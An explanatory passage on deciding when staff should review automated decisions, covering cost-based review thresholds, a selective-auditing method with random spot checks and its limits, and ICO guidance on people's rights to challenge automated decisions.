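If a review costs £20 and leaves a 1% chance of error, staff should check a £12,000 decision unless the software is at least 98.8% likely to be right. For a £200 decision, the threshold is 89%. A single confidence threshold for all decisions would waste reviews on small cases or skip too many large ones. Under this rule, staff never check a £20 decision, however doubtful it is, so the organisation also needs a random sample to find out whether small errors are adding up. If £20 would buy the claimant's food for a day, *L*, the loss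 assigned to an error, should be larger than £20.

The rule also depends on good estimates of *q*. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, developed a method that works even when the software's confidence scores are poor. People review every decision with a score below a threshold and spot-check a small random share of the rest. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents many errors in decisions that nobody checked, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With 1% spot checks and a target of letting 10% of errors escape, the increase is 890 times as large as the decrease.

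The share of errors that escape review settles at the target in the long run, but this can take a long time when errors are rare. With 1% spot checks and a step size of 0.01 for moving the threshold, the proof guarantees a result within one percentage point of the target only after 20,000 errors. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that reviewers are always right, and their guarantee counts every error equally. If 1,000 errors escape, the loss could be £100,000 if they are £100 awards, or £12 million if they are £12,000 awards. An agency that cares about the amount lost would need a version that counts pounds instead of errors.

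Sampling doesn't replace the legal rights of the people affected. Under the ICO's draft guidance, spot checks don't make human involvement in a system's decisions meaningful, because some decisions go unchecked. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), they also don't satisfy a person's right to have someone reconsider an automated decision, because the person must be able to start that review. The guidance also recommends tracking how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge. Challenges can uncover serious errors that a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss. But the people who challenge decisions are not a random sample, and those who don't understand a decision or don't have time to contest it may have lost just as much.
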